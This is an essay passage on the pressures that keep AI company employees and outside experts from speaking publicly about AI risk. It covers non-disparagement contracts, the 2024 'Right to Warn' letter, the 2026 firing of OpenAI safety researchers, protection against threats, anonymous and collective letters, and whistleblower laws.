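Shapira belongs to Elmore's organisation but objects to her psychoanalysing people, and asks whether she is alienating allies for little benefit. Mowshowitz, whom Elmore also criticises, argues that shouting at people or accusing them of bad faith convinces neither them nor most observers. Shaming might also deprive outsiders of information, because employees whom activists have just called sellouts may be less willing to talk. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, written from outside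 the AI companies, describes frequent conversations with staff who want outsiders to be well informed but don't want to betray their employer's trust. These conversations reveal a fair amount that isn't widely known.

Neither side has shown that its predictions are right. To support shaming, Elmore would need evidence that it leads safety researchers to refuse or leave jobs, or that it wins over politicians who would otherwise have trusted the companies. Refusals alone wouldn't be enough, because a company could hire someone less careful. Her opponents would need to find staff who stopped talking to outsiders, or declined to sign a public warning, because of how activists had treated them, and show that outsiders lost something important as a result.

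Public criticism could have both effects. It might discourage ten researchers from joining a company and also silence five who joined anyway. Someone could begin to measure this by asking researchers who recently received job offers what influenced their decisions, and by asking outside researchers to record how many company contacts they have before and after a campaign. Until then, an organiser could allow criticism of a named person's public choices, give that person a chance to reply, and keep guesses about their character out of the discussion.

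### Contracts that restrict former employees

Company staff also face legal limits. A confidentiality agreement protects secrets, such as the design of an unreleased model. A non-disparagement agreement forbids people to criticise the company, even if everything they say is already public.

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement or lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. AI Whistleblower Initiative's *New AIWI Resource* cites a LessWrong post saying that these agreements had bound more than 500 former employees for life, and that only five were publicly confirmed as released. The number actually released may be much higher. A journalist who had reported on the agreements was quite confident that OpenAI had released most people, and noted that the great majority of those who got the release email made no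 immediate public comment. According to The Information, OpenAI has since dropped the policy.

Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms, though more narrowly. In 2024 one of its co-founders wrote that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and was removing them because they conflicted with its mission. He added that anyone who had signed them was free to say so.

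The freedom to mention an agreement matters because silence can otherwise look like approval. Suppose a former employee on a panel praises a company's safety tests and mentions no failures. The audience can't tell whether the speaker saw none or had promised not to criticise the company. An organiser should ask every speaker beforehand whether any agreement limits what they can say, and tell the audience if one does. A speaker who can't answer even that question may be better suited to a technical subject unrelated to their old employer.

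In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

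The signatories asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to provide an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to let staff criticise them openly, as long as trade secrets were protected. Finally, they asked companies not to punish employees who made risk-related confidential information public after other channels had failed. This last request is the hardest for a company to grant, because it would have to trust each employee to judge when those channels had failed. OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline.

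### Whether companies discourage current staff from speaking

In autumn 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that investigates dangerous AI behaviour, published video interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Several spoke openly about extinction. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who signed the 2024 letter, put the chance at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. His colleague Mary Phuong invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

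Mowshowitz wrote that such interviews tend to feature former employees because companies discourage current ones from talking about the subject. He blamed mainly cultural pressure, and sometimes a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic, but gave no evidence. The only interviewee from Anthropic had already left the company, but the series is too small for this to prove much. According to smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that the sample contains too many members of safety teams. Palisade had also published only 12 of its 22 recorded interviews.

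Mowshowitz added that the most worried employees keep having to resign to talk, but his first example doesn't fit that claim. Robert O'Callahan, who worked on faster AI chips at Google, said he resigned because AI was already progressing too fast. In the statement Mowshowitz quotes, he doesn't mention any limit on what he could say. Other employees have spoken without resigning. Evan Hubinger has warned of human extinction while working at Anthropic, and hundreds of AI employees signed a call for a slowdown in July, according to Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’*.

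An AI company employee wrote on LessWrong that giving interviews without permission is a much bigger problem than posting something provocative on Twitter. Company press offices often require the right to edit a podcast. Giving an interview after the company has refused permission could get someone fired, though the employee distinguished this from being fired for their beliefs. Organisers who want a guest from an AI company should therefore ask for permission early, and agree on topics rather than a script.

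Other staff fear informal penalties. One insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, expected official complaints to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another felt uncomfortable even asking how to report a concern. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports employees who want to disclose risks, found that most insiders it surveyed didn't know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. The initiative campaigns for better protection, and staff who distrust their employers may have been more willing to answer its survey.

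The question became more urgent in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, the outside organisation that investigated the Hugging Face incident. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

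OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. They said OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns, and promised to keep working with outside assessors. But Chan (2026) noted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI didn't disclose what the researchers had done.

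Outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, its explanation may make other employees more cautious than necessary, because someone who doesn't know which conversation with METR broke the rules may avoid all such conversations. The three researchers fear this, though they can't speak for their former colleagues. OpenAI could reduce the problem by stating which type of disclosure it punished, without revealing the information itself.

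Companies restrict interviews and sensitive information, and some of their staff fear informal punishment. But it isn't established that companies generally discourage employees from discussing extinction, or that Anthropic is the strictest.

### Security, legal help and institutional backing

In 2026 a group of science-communication researchers wrote that universities and other institutions keep urging scientists to speak to the public, although hostility towards those who do is growing and support is often inadequate. The researchers consider hostility an occupational risk and think general calls for more engagement can do more harm than good. Anyone who invites an expert to debate AI risk is making a similar call on a small scale, and should be able to say what will happen if the expert gets threats.

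Some preparation takes little effort. The organiser can help a speaker remove a home address from public websites, which seems especially worthwhile after a list of executives' addresses was found. Before the event, the two of them can agree on who will read the speaker's messages, when to stop replying, and whom to call about a threat. Someone else should save the evidence so that the speaker doesn't have to reread it.

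Serious protection costs far more than the organiser of a small conference can promise to cover. Lisa-Maria Kellermayr, an Austrian doctor, spent over €100,000 on security after threats from opponents of vaccination and Covid-19 measures, before she died by suicide in 2022. The organiser could pay for a few hours with a lawyer, and an insurer or a large funder might cover rare emergencies for many events at once. The organiser should state the limits of this support in the invitation, because a vague promise is little help to someone who needs a guard that night.

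An employer can handle some attacks better than an individual, especially attacks from politicians. A university press office can answer a false accusation while the researcher continues other work. But employers have their own reputations to protect, and some have blamed scientists for speaking about sensitive subjects or pressed them to keep quiet. Before a controversial appearance, a researcher should therefore get the university's commitment to support them, ideally from a named person.

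Independent services can help when an employer won't. SafeScience in the Netherlands, Scicomm Support in Germany and the Researcher Support Consortium in the United States advise scientists who come under attack. The AI Whistleblower Initiative offers something similar to staff of AI companies. The Information reports that one unnamed company sent the initiative a cease-and-desist letter when it asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

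Researchers know little about whether preventive measures work. Interviews and similar evidence suggest that some universities and research institutes in Germany, Austria, Sweden and the Netherlands support their staff well, but even there, the response is often improvised and staff don't know what help exists. This evidence concerns scientists in general, and nobody seems to have tested whether any of these measures keeps AI experts in public debate.

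### Anonymous and collective statements

Anonymity protects a writer only if the text doesn't give them away. AIWI's list of disclosures includes a report that OpenAI built a custom version of ChatGPT to identify employees who had access to leaked information. If an anonymous critic quotes a document that only 25 employees received, and mentions a test that four of those 25 ran, the company has four suspects. An editor should remove such details, and perhaps paraphrase the text, since a distinctive style can also identify someone.

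The editor should know who the writer is and confirm their role to readers in general terms. Without this check, a stranger could invent an alarming story about an AI laboratory, and the laboratory could not disprove it.

People can also share the risk. Several people can write a text under a group's name so that no single author attracts all the abuse, but the group then needs a named contact, because it's otherwise unclear who answers for a mistake. Another option is to sign a collective letter, as the AI employees did in July. An employer can't easily punish one signatory without explaining why it spared the rest.

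It is hard to get the first signatures on a public letter. In an invented example, 60 employees agree with a letter. Five would sign even if nobody else did, and the other 55 would sign only if at least 30 others did. If the organiser publishes names as they come in, only those five will sign. If the organiser keeps the names secret and promises to publish them only after 31 people have signed, all 60 can sign safely. The employees have to trust the organiser with the list, and the organiser should put the threshold in writing before anyone signs.

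A collective letter doesn't protect anyone who expands on it afterwards, for example by making a stronger claim in an interview. Letters also hide disagreement, because 60 people will usually accept only a few general sentences. They are therefore a poor substitute for a debate, though they may show worried colleagues that others share their worry.

### Legal rights to speak

Legal protection helps even when an employer is hostile, but its scope is narrow. California's SB 53 was the first US state law with AI-specific whistleblower protections. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report certain dangers to the authorities or to someone in the company with the power to investigate. It doesn't give them the right to discuss the same concerns publicly. In the European Union, protection for AI whistleblowers starts in 2026.

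Members of the US Congress have proposed a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Alex Turner, who withdrew from LessWrong, called for whistleblower protections in a statement for a Senate hearing in September 2026. Such laws would mainly help people with evidence of wrongdoing or danger. A researcher who only wants to argue that superintelligence is unlikely, or that it will kill everyone, has no secret to disclose and still depends on their employer to tolerate what they say.

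A company could go further voluntarily by letting staff give personal opinions about AI risk in public without prior approval, provided they keep technical secrets and make clear that they aren't speaking for the company. Managers should have to give written reasons when they refuse permission or punish someone. A written promise is only useful if employees believe it, so the company could also publish how many requests it received and refused each year.

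Conference organisers could test some forms of support fairly easily, because they can count how many people accept their invitations. Suppose an organiser invites 200 experts and tells a randomly chosen half that the conference will provide legal advice and a person to handle abusive messages. If 35 of that half accept and only 20 of the others do, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide less than one time in thirty. The offer might also frighten some people by reminding them of the danger, in which case the first group would accept less often. The organiser should provide the support to everyone who comes, including those who weren't told about it, and ask all of them a year later whether they have spoken in public again.
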